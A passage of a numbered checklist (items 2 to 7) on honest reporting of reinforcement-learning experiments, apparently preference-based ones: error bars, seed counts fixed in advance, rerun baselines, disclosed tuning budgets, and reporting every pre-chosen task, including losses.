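2. After every ±, write whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error, and whether it measures variation between seeds or over training time.
3. Give the gap between two methods with an interval for the gap itself. Use a few trial runs to estimate how many seeds the comparison needs, then collect that number whatever the early results look like.
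4. Report the final score and the speed of learning separately. For a normalised return, print the formula and the reference agent's own return.
5. Rerun the baselines. List the labeller, number of queries, segment length, training steps, code and reward version next to the scores, since a missing entry can make a result impossible to compare.
6. Say how many settings each method was allowed to try, which score decided between them, and how many labels the trials used. Run the winners again on new seeds.
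7. Choose the tasks, budgets and main measure before the final runs, and report all of them, including the ones where the new method loses.
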